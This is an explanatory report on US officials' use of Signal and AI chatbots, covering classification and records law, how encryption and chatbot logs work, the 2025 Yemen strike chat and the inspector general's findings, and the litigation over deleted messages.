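# Consumer messaging apps and AI assistants in government and military decision-making

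## Official channels, records law and how chat apps and chatbots work

Government officials increasingly do their written work on products built for the general public. Ministers, military commanders and their aides use commercial messaging apps, such as Signal and WhatsApp, which the government does not run, to make decisions. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, they have also given AI assistants drafts, files and questions. Governments offer official channels for the same work, meaning messaging, email and AI systems that keep records and that they have approved for a given kind of information.

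The quickest tool for a discussion is often not one that protects it or keeps a record of it. In the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), the US Defense Department's internal watchdog reviewed seven earlier inquiries and found that staff used unapproved services for various reasons. Some thought the apps looked secure, while others worked in offices that were unprepared for remote work when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Ignorance of the rules explains little of this, since 96 percent of the components that answered a department survey said their people knew the risks and had training in them. But the chief information officer's staff conceded that the department's own tools do not fully meet commanders' need to exchange unclassified messages securely with allied forces, so at least some of the rule-breaking reflects shortcomings in those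 tools.

### Levels of sensitivity

US rules sort government information by how much harm its release could do. The broadest category is nonpublic information, which is anything the government has not cleared for release, including routine information. Some nonpublic information also carries another label with its own criteria. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) described these categories in its report on the Defense Secretary's use of Signal.

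| Label | Test | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpublic | Nobody has cleared it for public release | Nobody has to; this is the default |
| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect it | Whoever holds the document when it is created |
| Confidential | Disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security | An official with original classification authority |
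| Secret | The same, with "serious damage" | The same |
| Top Secret | The same, with "exceptionally grave damage" | The same |

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) includes personal data, companies' proprietary information and much defense business. Officials may not use the label to hide a breach of the law or to spare an agency embarrassment.

Original classification authority is the power to decide that information is classified, and at what level. Under Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, the President, the Vice President and agency heads hold this power and can delegate it. The official has to find that the government owns or controls the information, that it falls into one of eight categories (including military plans and intelligence sources), and that its release would do damage the official could describe. An official who has significant doubt about whether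 to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one who has significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one.

Most people who mark a document Secret are following a classification guide issued by someone with the authority to do so, not making their own judgment. For example, the guide for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, classifies the operational movement of aircraft as Secret. An official can also classify a combination of facts that are each unclassified, so someone who pastes ten unclassified documents into one chat window may be putting classified information there.

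The same officials handle declassification, and each may declassify only information within his or her own responsibility. Information is normally declassified on a date the classifier set at the start, automatically after 25 years for records of permanent historical value, after someone requests a review, or when an agency systematically reviews its old files. Staff must mark the material as declassified before they handle it as unclassified. Within the Defense Department, the Secretary can overrule any other classifier and can be overruled only by the President.

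A senior official accused of leaking secrets can therefore make a serious defense that they had decided the information was not secret. That defense does not cover the choice of channel. The department's Instruction 8170.01 bars staff from putting any nonpublic information on a messaging service the department does not control, "regardless of the service's perceived appearance of security". Staff may use a personal account only when three conditions are all met: there is an emergency or another critical mission need, official means are unavailable, impractical or unreliable, and the use serves the government's interest; convenience is not a valid reason.

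It was less clear who could waive the ban. A 2023 memorandum gave the final decision to the department's chief information security officer, but the March 2025 version of the instruction left out that process. The chief information officer's staff admitted to the DoD Office of Inspector General that the policies caused confusion.

The hardware staff may use also depends on how sensitive the information is. Staff may handle CUI on ordinary government phones, and on enrolled personal ones, if they use apps the department manages. Classified messages must travel over a classified network, which is a government network separated from the public internet, or under encryption that the National Security Agency has approved. A few special devices let senior leaders work across these levels. The department also lets people install apps such as Signal on government phones for personal use, so finding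 the app on a phone does not show how the person uses it.

### What the law requires officials to keep

Records law exists so that courts, auditors and historians can find out what officials did. The main statute for US agencies is the Federal Records Act of 1950. The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* defines a federal record as recorded information, in any form, that an agency makes or receives while conducting public business and keeps, or ought to keep, as evidence of what it did or because the data have value.

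Whether a message ought to be kept depends on its content, so deleting it does not change whether it is a record. A text approving a military operation is a record no matter which phone it is on, while a text about being late for lunch is not. Congress explicitly added digital information to the definition in 2014. When people disagree about whether something is a record, the Archivist of the United States decides for all agencies.

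The same 2014 law created the 20-day rule, in Title 44, section 2911 of the U.S. Code. An executive branch employee who creates or sends a record from a non-official account must either copy an official account at the time or forward a complete copy to one within 20 days. Intentional violation is grounds for discipline, "as determined by the appropriate supervisor". That is a real threat to a clerk, but probably less of one to a cabinet secretary, whose supervisor is the president.

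The 20-day rule fits chatbots badly, because the statute defines electronic messages as email and other systems "used for purposes of communicating between individuals", and a chatbot is not an individual. An official could therefore argue that the rule does not cover a prompt to ChatGPT. That argument would remove only the deadline. The prompt could still be a record, since the definition of a record is not limited to communication between individuals, and agency heads would still have a separate duty to make and preserve adequate documentation of decisions.

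The White House keeps its papers under a different statute. Presidents owned their papers until the 1970s. Soon after he resigned, Richard Nixon made an agreement with the government that would have allowed his office tapes to be destroyed eventually. Congress took those materials by statute, and in 1978 it passed the Presidential Records Act, which makes the official records of later presidents public property. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) explains how the act works. A sitting president has exclusive control of the records but may destroy them only in narrow circumstances. The Archivist takes custody when the term ends. The public has no access for the first five years, and the president can close some categories for up to 12 years. Former and sitting presidents can still claim privilege after that.

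The Presidential Records Act covers the president, the vice president and the staff who advise them, including the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and military policy from the White House. Other parts of the president's Executive Office, such as the budget office, count as agencies and keep federal records. When the national security adviser and the Defense Secretary share a group chat, the adviser's messages fall under the Presidential Records Act and the secretary's under the Federal Records Act. Both acts have similar copying requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Messaging Recordkeeping Requirements*.

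A court is now considering whether the White House has to obey the 1978 act. On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the whole act unconstitutional. By custom, the office's opinions bind the executive branch but not the courts. It relied on the long tradition of presidents owning their papers and argued that the act expands Congress's power at the president's expense. The White House issued new guidance within days. According to the American Historical Association, which sued, the White House made preservation voluntary and told staff not to keep text messages except in narrow circumstances. Judge John D. Bates said at a hearing that the guidance appeared to leave out disappearing messages such as Signal chats, the television station KEYT reported.

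On May 20 Bates ordered White House officials to comply with the Presidential Records Act. He held that the statute does not allow "discretionary deletion or piecemeal preservation" and that staff must copy texts from non-official accounts to official ones within 20 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). The order binds the White House Office, the National Security Council and the president's advisers, according to American Oversight, another plaintiff. CBS News also lists the Council of Economic Advisers. The order does not bind Donald Trump or JD Vance personally.

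The government's case must overcome a 1977 Supreme Court decision that upheld the seizure of Nixon's papers. The Office of Legal Counsel calls that decision both distinguishable and wrong. The Congressional Research Service replies that the office's opinion never addressed the constitutional clause that lets Congress make rules for federal property. That reply relies on the disputed act, which declared the papers federal property, though Bates accepted that the government has a property interest in what its officials produce. The research service's point about severability seems harder to answer, because only one provision gives Congress access to a former president's records, and a court could strike it and leave the duty to preserve records intact. According to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers* (2026), the administration also argues that keeping everything is a burden and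 discourages frank advice. At the appeal hearing on October 16, the judges pressed the administration's lawyer to say where a president's power over his papers would end, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, but an agency can search only what it has and has no duty to recreate what is gone. Henry Kissinger had removed notes of his telephone calls from the State Department and given them to the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that, even if he had been wrong to take them, the department was not withholding the notes because it no longer possessed them. A federal appeals court in Washington limited that ruling's effect in 2016, when it ruled that keeping an agency head's work emails in a private account does not by itself exempt them from the act. This helps a requester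 only while the emails exist. The act does not cover the National Security Council, which the same court ruled in 1996 is not an agency, so requesters must wait out the Presidential Records Act's five-year period.

### One message through an encrypted app

Signal uses end-to-end encryption, which means that only the sender's and receivers' devices can decrypt a message. If an aide messages a general on Signal, the company that carries the message cannot read it.

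When the aide and the general installed Signal, their phones each generated pairs of keys, kept the private keys, and sent the public ones to Signal's server. When the aide writes to the general, the aide's phone fetches the general's public keys and combines them with its own private keys. In the simplest version, the aide's phone holds a secret number *a* and publishes *g^a*, and the general's phone holds *b* and publishes *g^b*, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. The aide's phone raises *g^b* to the power *a*, the general's raises *g^a* to the power *b*, and both get *g^(ab)*. An eavesdropper who sees both public values has no practical way to compute that number. Signal uses a variant based on elliptic curves, runs several such exchanges together, and in 2023 added a method designed to withstand quantum computers.

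The phones turn the shared number into a key, and the aide's phone scrambles the message with it. Signal's server passes the scrambled text to the general's phone, which derives the same key and unscrambles it. The phones then discard that key and derive a new one for the next message, so a thief who steals today's key cannot read last month's intercepted traffic. Signal still learns where each message is going, because its server has to deliver it, but the company keeps very little of that information. WhatsApp, which uses the same encryption design, keeps more.

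End-to-end encryption protects a message well in transit, even from the company that runs the app, but the protection ends when the message appears as ordinary text on the recipient's screen. Spyware on a general's phone can read whatever the general reads, and so can anyone holding the phone while it is unlocked.

Group chats make this worse, because the app encrypts each message for every member, whoever they are. The app can check that a key belongs to an account, but not whether the account's owner has a security clearance. This is how a journalist could receive strike times in the March 2025 chat about Yemen even though the encryption worked.

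Messages can also be copied in other ways. Signal and WhatsApp let users link a laptop by scanning a code with their phone, after which the laptop also receives every new message. An attacker who tricks an official into scanning the wrong code receives those messages too. Anyone in a chat can take a screenshot. WhatsApp can back up chats to Apple's or Google's cloud, where they are not end-to-end encrypted unless the user has turned on encrypted backups. An archiving service copies messages from a chat app into a store so that an agency can keep them as the law requires, but attackers can target that copy as well.

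With disappearing messages, a participant sets a timer for the chat, from seconds to four weeks on Signal, and each phone deletes its own copy when the time is up. On Signal, the timer starts for the sender when the message is sent and for each recipient when they read it. This is sensible security because a stolen phone exposes only what is still on it, but the timer doesn't delete screenshots. It can also conflict with the 20-day rule, because an official who sets a one-week timer and plans to forward the chat on day 15 will have nothing left to forward. Anyone who wants to use the timer and keep a lawful record has to copy each message before it is deleted, preferably when it is sent.

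### One prompt through a chatbot

The aide might also paste a draft memo into a public chatbot, meaning an AI assistant used through the company's ordinary service outside government systems, and ask for a shorter version. The connection to the provider is encrypted, as with online banking. But the provider is the recipient, and its servers decrypt the memo because a conventional chatbot service has to give the model readable text. Signal, by contrast, only relays messages it cannot read.

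On the server, the service adds its own instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation to the user's message, converts everything into the numerical units the model processes, and generates the answer. The earlier turns are included each time because the model does not retain them, so a sensitive paragraph pasted at the start can be processed again with every later question. Automated filters may scan the exchange for misuse and flag it for an employee to read. The service then usually saves a prompt log, which is a record of what the user asked and what the system answered, along with any uploaded file.

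The account and its settings determine how long the log lasts and whether the company trains on it. In 2025 OpenAI could train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, and it normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. Google's Gemini app kept chats for 18 months by default, or for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had not trained on consumer chats by default, but that year it began asking users to choose whether to allow this. It would keep chats for up to five years if the user agreed and for about 30 days if the user refused.

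Companies often rewrite these terms, and a court can overrule them. For several months in 2025, the judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. Training is the hardest step to undo, because nobody can reliably remove a memo from a model that has been trained on it. Researchers have recovered passages of training text word for word from finished models, although the odds of this happening to any single memo are low.

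Business chatbot accounts differ from consumer accounts more in their contract terms than in how they work. The large providers promise by default not to train on business customers' data, and the customer's administrators can set retention periods and export logs. Some customers can arrange for the provider to keep nothing after it returns the answer. The text still reaches the provider's servers in readable form, and a contract does not make those servers an official channel.

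An approved government chatbot runs in an environment that a government has authorised for specific kinds of information. US civilian agencies rely on a security review programme called FedRAMP. The Defense Department grades cloud services by impact level, with levels 4 and 5 for controlled unclassified information (CUI) and level 6 for Secret information. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own chatbot service, is approved for CUI. For classified work, the government or a cleared contractor has to install the model on a classified network. The DoD Office of Inspector General gives the example of SIPRNET, which carries Secret traffic. Prompts stay inside the network, so the company that built the model may see little or nothing of how people use it.

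None of these arrangements guarantees a record. The setting that best protects secrets, in which the provider stores nothing, also leaves no log of prompts, much as a short disappearing-message timer on Signal leaves no messages. An agency that wants to keep the exchange as a federal record has to save its own copy.

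## The Signal group chat about the March 2025 strikes in Yemen

On March 15, 2025, US forces began bombing the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen and had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. About two hours before the first strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted the schedule in a Signal group chat called "Houthi PC small group". The chat's 19 members included Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor-in-chief of *The Atlantic*, whom the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, had added by mistake.

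Goldberg published an account on March 24 but left out the operational details. Hegseth told reporters that "nobody was texting war plans", and the CIA director and the director of national intelligence told Congress that nothing in the chat was classified. *The Atlantic* published the details on March 26. The same day, the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

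The DoD Office of Inspector General issued its report (DODIG-2026-021) on December 2, after interviewing ten current and former officials under oath. The office has authority only over the Defense Department, so it did not judge the conduct of Waltz, Vice President JD Vance or CIA Director John Ratcliffe, who all wrote in the chat. It also did not try to determine whether anyone had committed a crime.

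### The debate about whether to strike

Waltz set up the group so that senior officials could coordinate over the next 72 hours. On March 14 he told them that a paper recording the president's instructions was in their "high side inboxes", meaning their email on a classified network. The chat transcript, which the DoD Office of Inspector General reprinted from *The Atlantic*, shows that they argued about the decision itself on Signal, even though they had this official channel.

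Vance wrote that he thought they were making a mistake. He said only 3 percent of US trade runs through the Suez Canal, compared with 40 percent of Europe's, and he feared the public would not understand why the strikes were necessary. He doubted that Trump realised how inconsistent they were with his message on Europe, and he worried that oil prices would jump. Vance offered to keep these concerns to himself if the others agreed to go ahead, but he thought there was a strong argument for waiting a month.

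He got some support from the intelligence agencies. Joe Kent, who represented the Director of National Intelligence, wrote that nothing time-sensitive was driving the schedule and that they would have the same options in a month. Ratcliffe wrote that the CIA was already mobilising assets, but that a delay would not harm the agency and would give it time to find better starting points for watching Houthi leaders.

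Hegseth agreed that waiting a few weeks would not fundamentally change things, but he wanted to go ahead. He wrote that if they waited, the plan could leak and make them look indecisive, or events in Israel and Gaza could keep them from starting on their own terms. He promised to enforce "100% OPSEC", or operational security, if they paused. Waltz argued that European navies could not defend against the Houthis' missiles and drones, so the United States would have to reopen the shipping lanes sooner or later. He added that officials were working out how to charge the Europeans for it.

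Vance then gave way and told Hegseth to go ahead if Hegseth thought they should, but added that he hated "bailing Europe out again". Stephen Miller, a senior White House aide, appears to have ended the discussion by writing that, as he had heard it, the president had given a green light.

Most of the later argument was about the strike times, but this exchange better shows why records laws exist. The vice president objected to the timing of a military operation, suspected that the president had not seen a contradiction in his own policy, and dropped the objection within hours. Historians and congressional committees would want to know that, as European governments would have at the time, along with Washington's plan to demand payment from them. None of this debate remained on Hegseth's phone by March 27, when the department took screenshots of the chat.

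### From a Secret email to a Signal message

General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command, emailed the strike plan to Hegseth's office at 8:54 p.m. Eastern time on March 14. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, he sent it over SIPRNET and marked it Secret and not releasable to foreign nationals. The plan covered the targets, weapons, aircraft and timing. The copy in Hegseth's information packet the next morning was marked Secret at the top and bottom of every page.

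Hegseth spoke to Kurilla at 11:35 a.m. on March 15. Nine minutes later he told the chat that the mission was going ahead and gave this schedule:

| Time (Eastern) | What Hegseth said would happen |
|---|---|
| 12:15 p.m. | The first group of F-18 jets launches |
| 1:45 p.m. | The first F-18 strike window opens, and MQ-9 strike drones launch |
| 2:10 p.m. | More F-18s launch |
| 2:15 p.m. | The drones reach their targets |
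| 3:36 p.m. | The second F-18 strike starts, and ships launch the first Tomahawk missiles |

The chat's members learned of the first launch 31 minutes ahead, the first strike two hours ahead, and the second strike almost four hours ahead. Hegseth also noted that the man targeted first was at his known location.

The DoD Office of Inspector General compared the message with Kurilla's email and found that the details matched. Both also contained the sentence "We are currently clean on OPSEC". Kurilla sent revised times at 12:55 p.m. that differed from those in the chat, so Hegseth must have been working from the previous evening's email.

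The strikes began at about 1:45 p.m. Three minutes later, Waltz wrote in the chat that a building had collapsed. When Vance asked what he meant, Waltz explained that US forces had identified the Houthis' top missile man as he walked into his girlfriend's building. Anyone reading that could infer how closely the Americans had been watching him. Waltz may have revealed more about intelligence methods than Hegseth did in the message that gets most of the attention. The Pentagon's watchdog had no power to examine what Waltz disclosed.

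### Hegseth's claim that he declassified the details

Hegseth declined to be interviewed but sent a one-page statement on July 25, which the DoD Office of Inspector General published. He wrote that he was an original classification authority and had made an "unclassified summary" from "non-specific general details" in Kurilla's briefing, which were either not classified or safe to declassify. He said he wanted to alert the others because they would soon notify partner countries and, within hours, give media interviews. When the report became public in December, Hegseth called it a "total exoneration".

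The DoD Office of Inspector General agreed with Hegseth that, as Secretary, he had the authority to overrule Central Command on the classification of the department's information. It therefore concluded that he had sent sensitive, nonpublic operational information that he had determined did not need classification, rather than that he had leaked classified information.

This counts in Hegseth's favour, but it depends heavily on his word. Kurilla's email had no markings on individual paragraphs, so under the department's rules all of it counted as Secret. Central Command's classification guide would have made the aircraft movements Secret anyway. The details therefore stayed classified until Hegseth declassified them, and the DoD Office of Inspector General cites no record that he did so before he sent them. A Central Command official said in mid-April that, as far as the command knew, nobody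 had asked to declassify the information and it was still Secret. The command sometimes declassifies details of an operation, but typically only after it ends.

An official who classifies information orally in an emergency must confirm the decision in writing within seven days, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's companion review. Hegseth's written account of his decision to declassify came 132 days after the message, in response to an investigation. The message listed aircraft types and launch times to the minute, so "non-specific" does not describe it well.

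### The personal phone and the unapproved app

The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that Hegseth violated DoD Instruction 8170.01 both by doing official business on a personal phone and by using Signal for it. The instruction's ban also covers unclassified nonpublic information, so he would have violated it even if he had validly declassified everything.

The instruction's exception for emergencies does not apply when official means would work. Hegseth spent March 15 at his home on Fort McNair, an army post in Washington, where the department had set up a temporary secure room for classified work. A military assistant and a communications specialist were with him. The specialist's job is to connect the Secretary with senior officials anywhere, on classified or unclassified systems. Hegseth held several classified conversations with Central Command from the secure room. The DoD Office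 of Inspector General found that he had multiple secure ways to give the people in the Signal chat the same details.

Hegseth's statement makes the exception harder to claim. He wrote that the full details had gone out separately on SIPRNET and that the Signal message added nothing of substance. If so, the operation did not need the Signal message, and the instruction rules out convenience as a reason. Hegseth could have told the other officials to check their classified email without listing any times. That would also have addressed a defender's possible argument that the officials were probably not at classified terminals on a Saturday and that a quick notice on their phones was useful. One official told the DoD Office of Inspector General that Hegseth and others used different Signal groups partly to alert staff to check their official accounts.

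Another possible defense is that Hegseth gave himself permission. The instruction lets the heads of the department's components approve outside apps, though it was unclear who had final authority. In his statement, Hegseth did not claim to have approved an exception.

The department had also explained what would count as a legitimate exception. The DoD Office of Inspector General lists at least ten policies and memoranda on the subject since 2015. In 2018, for example, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan described an official who is out of the office, has no access to official channels and needs to send an urgent email about a mission, which is nearly the opposite of Hegseth's situation on March 15.

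### How the messages disappeared

On April 30 the DoD Office of Inspector General asked for Hegseth's Signal messages from around the day of the strikes. The department supplied screenshots of his phone from March 27, which start with Waltz's message about the collapsed building. The strike schedule was missing because someone in the group had set messages to disappear.

The screenshots show roughly when, although this takes some inference. Waltz wrote about the building at 1:48 p.m. Eastern time on March 15, but Hegseth's phone displays the message at 1:48 a.m. on March 16. A message Hegseth sent at 5:20 p.m. likewise appears at 5:20 a.m. The phone's clock was therefore 12 hours ahead of Washington, which fits Hegseth's trip to Asia that week. The table corrects for this.

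| Date (Eastern time) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 13 or 14 | Hegseth joins the chat, which has a one-week timer | Inferred from the phone's clock |
| March 15, 11:44 a.m. | Hegseth sends the strike schedule | Hegseth's statement |
| March 15, between noon and 1:48 p.m. | Waltz changes the timer to four weeks | Inferred from the phone's clock |
| March 22, about 11:44 a.m. | The schedule disappears from Hegseth's phone | Inferred from the one-week timer |
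| March 24 | *The Atlantic* publishes its first article | Public record |
| Between March 25 and 27 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent changes the timer to eight hours | Inferred from the phone's clock |
| March 27 | The department takes screenshots of the remaining messages | The department's account |
| April 4 | The 20-day limit for copying the schedule to an official account expires | Counted from March 15 |

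The department's lawyers said Waltz changed the timer on March 16, perhaps because they read the date off the phone. They explained that a new timer applies only to later messages. The schedule therefore kept its one-week timer, while the congratulations sent after the strikes had a four-week timer and survived. If the one-week timer worked normally, it deleted Hegseth's copy of the schedule two days before the public learned of the chat.

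In an unsigned statement to the DoD Office of Inspector General in September, the lawyers argued that Hegseth had met the 20-day limit because the department had saved what was on his phone on day 12. They blamed the gaps on his travel and on a timer that someone else had set. The Inspector General's office rejected this account. It had received no supporting documents, and it found that Hegseth and his office had failed to keep the records as the law requires.

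The law requires a complete copy, so an incomplete one on day 12 is not enough. The excuse about travel isn't convincing either, because Hegseth could have taken a screenshot in seconds or asked one of the two aides at his house to copy the message. Bessent's later change to the timer suggests that Waltz was not the only member who could alter it. Software can also copy messages automatically, and weeks later a photographer caught Waltz using a modified version of Signal built for that purpose.

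Bessent's eight-hour timer could not have erased the debate or the schedule, because it too applied only to new messages. It would have erased anything the members later wrote about the leak, unless someone copied it first. Bessent may have wanted only to limit the damage from a group that was no longer private, and there is no evidence of another motive.

### The risk to the pilots

If the Houthis had obtained the schedule, they might have been able to counter the American forces or move people and equipment out of the way. The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded that Hegseth had created a risk that the mission would fail or that US pilots would be harmed, although neither happened.

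Hegseth disagreed, writing that he had described only overt actions that any observer in the area could see, that the details were useless without others he had left out, and that the mission was a complete success. But an observer would not have known about the takeoffs half an hour in advance, or that a second wave would strike at 3:36 p.m. Hegseth is right that he named no target or place, so a Houthi reader would not have known which building to leave. That reader would still have learned that the Americans had located someone important and planned to strike him at 1:45 p.m., and every senior Houthi could have moved. The mission's success is weak evidence that the message was safe, because it depended partly on Goldberg's silence and on nobody having compromised any other phone in the group.

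The DoD Office of Inspector General's report on Hegseth made only one recommendation, which was that Central Command check that its staff mark each paragraph of a classified document. Central Command had sent its email on the right network with the right classification. It replied that five training courses already covered paragraph marking, and the office closed the matter. The office made no recommendation about Hegseth because it considered his use of Signal one instance of a department-wide problem. Waltz, who had created the chat, lost his post on May 1, 2025, but Trump nominated him as ambassador to the United Nations the same day.

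### Missing evidence, other chats and a cable to the office

The DoD Office of Inspector General relied on *The Atlantic*'s transcript of the chat because Hegseth's office refused to hand over his phone and the department withheld a fuller version. White House lawyers had compiled that version from participants' phones and published material. The department had disclosed it in a lawsuit over the deleted messages, but would not give it to the inspector general, arguing that the department had not created it.

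The department's lawyers questioned that transcript because it omits at least one message on Hegseth's phone. They did not identify the message, but a likely candidate is Vance's "This chat's kind of dead. Anything going on?" In the screenshots, it appears after a notice that Goldberg had left the group, so he could not have copied it. Relying on a magazine does little to weaken the main findings, because Hegseth confirmed in writing that he sent the 11:44 message and the screenshots match the corresponding part of the published transcript.

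The refusal to hand over the phone protected Hegseth's other chats from scrutiny more than it protected the chat about the Yemen strikes. Eight officials told the DoD Office of Inspector General that he used Signal on his personal phone for other official business. Five of them described additional groups, in which he and others arranged meetings and handled press inquiries. One group, "Defense Team Huddle", included people from outside the department. An official in that group said Hegseth occasionally used it to assign staff tasks, such as drafting a directive.

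One official said that Hegseth had posted the same information about the Yemen strikes in another group chat, "Defense Team Huddle". The DoD Office of Inspector General could not verify this because the official did not supply the messages and investigators had no other way to get them. If the claim is true, Hegseth deliberately sent the information to outsiders, which would be harder to excuse than not noticing a journalist whom Waltz had added.

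Phones that can transmit or record are not allowed in the Secretary's Pentagon office suite, so at Hegseth's request his military assistant had a system installed that let Hegseth use his phone from inside while it stayed outside. A cable connected the phone to a keyboard, mouse and monitor in the suite. The communications team told the DoD Office of Inspector General that it put the system into use on February 27, 2025, and that officials removed it by late April.

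Hegseth said that he had wanted easier access to "non-official" communications during the workday and that the system complied with security rules. The communications team agreed that it complied, but the DoD Office of Inspector General could not tell because the system was gone before anyone could inspect it. The system gave Hegseth access at his desk to an unapproved channel, on the same phone that officials say he used for government work. It had little to do with the March 15 message, which he sent on a day he spent at home.

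### Seven earlier inquiries

The second report of December 2, DODIG-2026-022, supports the claim that Hegseth's behaviour was part of a wider problem. In it, the DoD Office of Inspector General reviewed seven of its own reports from March 2021 to October 2024. Those reports contained 48 recommendations, 22 of which were still open on September 24, 2025.

| Report | What the investigators looked at or found | Recommendations still open |
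|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Some offices were unprepared for pandemic telework, and staff turned to unapproved video apps and personal devices | 0 of 3 |
| June 2021 | The head of the Defense Digital Service used an unapproved app for official business | 0 of 1 |
| March 2022 | Approved tools did not meet all of the regional commands' needs for talking to foreign partners | 3 of 13 |
| February 2023 | Staff used unapproved apps, and some of the department's own app stores offered risky ones | 9 of 16 |
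| November 2023 | The security of messages about moving military equipment to Ukraine | 6 of 7 |
| July 2024 | Air force staff at a Ukraine supply hub in Romania mishandled classified and sensitive data | 0 of 3 |
| October 2024 | Security had improved in the Ukraine supply mission, but staff still needed training and reminders | 4 of 5 |

The use of unapproved apps for official business therefore began before Hegseth took office and occurred under both parties. An eighth report, from January 2025, also noted the practice while examining how the department handled the hospitalisations of Hegseth's predecessor, Lloyd Austin. The DoD Office of Inspector General left this report out of the count because it had too little detail to analyse.

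The staff in these cases often had better excuses than Hegseth, who had a secure room and someone to operate the equipment. The airmen in Romania sent official information through personal devices and outside apps, but the air force had given them neither guidance on what was classified in their mission nor the equipment to work through approved channels. The regional commands had tools that some foreign partners could not use, for technical or cultural reasons or because they lacked computer skills. Officials in these positions had to choose between breaking a rule and doing their jobs badly.

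The closest precedent is probably the case of Brett Goldstein, who ran the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon's in-house team of software specialists. After complaints about his conduct in the spring of 2020, investigators found that he regularly discussed official business on an unauthorised messaging and calling app and condoned his staff doing the same. Of his 11 subordinates, five had the impression that the team discussed classified or sensitive matters there, and four thought it used the app to avoid records and freedom of information rules. These impressions don't prove that either happened. The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended that the Defense Secretary take "appropriate action" and has since closed the recommendation.

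### The recommendations the department resisted

The DoD Office of Inspector General made six new recommendations. The department agreed to clarify who can waive the ban on outside apps and to have its intelligence and security office share what it learns with the chief information officer. It partly agreed to three other recommendations and rejected one.

The most useful recommendation is probably that the department provide approved tools that are easy to use, work on phones, reach foreign partners and keep records. The chief information officer's staff partly agreed. They pointed to the department's existing secure networks and collaboration tools, but conceded the gap in messaging with allied forces and said they were testing ways to close it.

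Outsiders can't easily judge how far this work has got. DefenseScoop's *Watchdog wants defense CIO to supply evidence of improvements in ‘Signalgate’ aftermath* reported in December 2025 that the department had been developing new messaging options since March, but that few details were public. Pentagon spokespersons did not answer DefenseScoop's questions. In April 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General still listed the recommendation as open, meaning it had not yet confirmed a fix.

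The DoD Office of Inspector General wrote in its report on Hegseth that better training for senior officials, if they followed it, would "eliminate noncompliance". This is true only because it assumes that officials would follow the training. The department's intelligence and security office had already concluded that the problem was compliance, not awareness. It also cited a 2022 research project on unauthorised disclosures, which attributed them partly to managers who think they "outrank" the need for training.

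The DoD Office of Inspector General wanted a course with a test for political appointees, generals, admirals and senior civil servants. The chief information officer's staff proposed one-on-one sessions given by each leader's own security office. This targets the right people, but it leaves subordinates to correct their bosses. The staff rejected another proposal, to cover outside messaging apps in the annual cyber course that everyone takes, as redundant because a different mandatory course already covers the subject. The Inspector General's office replied that existing training was insufficient, since people kept breaking the rules.

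The sharpest disagreement was over whether to find out how common it is for staff to use outside apps for official business. The DoD Office of Inspector General asked for a department-wide assessment of who uses them, what they share and how often. The intelligence and security office said it had no authority to search staff phones broadly and could not examine private ones without consent or legal process. It doubted that anyone would approve a survey asking people whether they break the rules, or that the answers would help. It also argued that use was probably so widespread that measuring it would not improve policy.

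The privacy concerns are reasonable, but an anonymous survey would avoid most of them. The last argument is much weaker. The department can know that a practice is common without knowing which units lack proper tools and which simply prefer Signal, and those problems need different solutions.

Instead, the office offered a smaller risk assessment and two questions in a data call planned for 2027. One would ask whether leaders know if their staff use outside apps for official business, with a caveat that leaders should not ask their staff directly. The DoD Office of Inspector General said the two questions were neither timely nor sufficient. In April 2026, it still listed the recommendation for a full assessment as open.

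## Court cases over deleted messages in the United States

American Oversight, a nonprofit that requests and publishes government records, sued over the Yemen chat on March 25, 2025, the day after Goldberg's first article. It named the five agency heads in the chat: Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, CIA Director John Ratcliffe, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. It also sued Rubio as acting archivist of the United States, the official who is supposed to make sure that agencies keep their records.

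The 13-month case helps explain why officials who break records law are rarely punished. Deliberately destroying a federal record is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, but only the Justice Department can prosecute it, and the department answers to the president. A citizen who wants the law enforced has to find another way to bring the matter to court.

### What a private group can sue over

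The Federal Records Act gives private citizens no right to sue, so American Oversight relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful conduct by federal agencies. In *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that people can sue under that act when an agency's record-keeping rules are inadequate, or when an agency head or the archivist refuses to seek the attorney general's help. But they cannot sue over the usual complaint, that an employee destroyed records against the agency's own rules.

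In 1980, in the case about Kissinger's telephone notes, the Supreme Court held that Congress intended officials, rather than private parties, to enforce the Federal Records Act. Congress responded in 1984 by giving the archivist more duties, but it did not give private parties a right to sue. Agency heads must notify the archivist of any actual or threatened unlawful destruction of their records. If someone has unlawfully removed records, agency heads must also start an action through the attorney general to recover them. When an agency head fails to act or takes part in the wrongdoing, the archivist must ask the attorney general to start an action and must notify Congress.

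This works well enough when a departing clerk takes files, but in the Yemen case the disappearing messages belonged to the agency heads themselves, including the archivist.

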